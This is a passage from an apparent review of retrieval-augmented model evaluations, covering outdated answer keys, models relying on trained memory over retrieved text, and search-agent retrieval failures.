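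#### Answer keys with dates

A reference answer can also go out of date. An Olympic record in ClashEval is correct only until someone breaks it, and Hu and colleagues found expired answers in the question sets they reviewed. A model that gives the current answer then appears to have ignored an accurate document.

RAGuard has a similar problem. PolitiFact judged each claim by the facts at the time, but the published prompt gives the model only the claim and the context, with no date. One claim concerns job growth in the 2000s, and the search found accurate figures for 2024. Zeng and colleagues count the resulting error as a failure to handle misleading evidence, and note that people would struggle with the case too. Adding each claim's date to the prompt would show how much of the problem comes from the missing date rather than the evidence.

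### Newer models and larger collections

RAGuard tested models from 2025 or earlier, and laboratories have since released much stronger ones, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The old percentages are weak evidence about these newer models. The limit on detectable errors and the rule for when to defer still apply to them, because neither depends on how a model works.

Two studies suggest that recent models sometimes rely more on memory than the tests with false documents imply. *IRB* (2026) reports that leading models that know the answer tend to keep it when retrieval is incorrect, and that reasoning models make fewer errors then. But "incorrect" retrieval there may only mean that the search missed the right page, which is easier to handle than a page that states a falsehood.

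In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a study of answers to scientific questions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored well on the official measures but poorly on faithfulness to the retrieved text. The paper concludes that they answered mostly from trained knowledge when the context was noisy. A low faithfulness score cannot show whether they were right to do so, because a model scores low whether the text it ignores is useful or bad.

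As models learn more, they become more likely to answer questions about public facts correctly from memory, so a document must be more reliable before a model should defer to it. If a model answers a question correctly 99 percent of the time and 95 percent of the documents in a collection are sound, the model is about five times as likely as the document to be right when they disagree. But even a very capable model is unlikely to know a company's refund rules or this week's rota from training. Most of these tests use encyclopedia facts, examination questions and well-known medical advice, so they provide little evidence about cases where the model has to rely entirely on clues in the documents.

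Tests that place the right passage in the prompt leave out the difficulty of finding it, which working systems also face. Pavlíček and colleagues checked the same 293 claims against small stores of selected evidence and then against full collections, including about twenty million Wikipedia passages. With a single search per claim, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and more elaborate search procedures did not recover the loss.

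Pagadala and colleagues found that better search results are not always enough. They put a page with the right answer at the top of the first results, but their two search agents opened a page with the decisive evidence in fewer than half of the runs. When they placed the decisive passages directly in the prompt, one agent, Qwen3.5, answered correctly in 44 of 50 runs. In 19 of 51 runs, the other agent, Nemotron, kept searching until it reached its limit and gave no answer.
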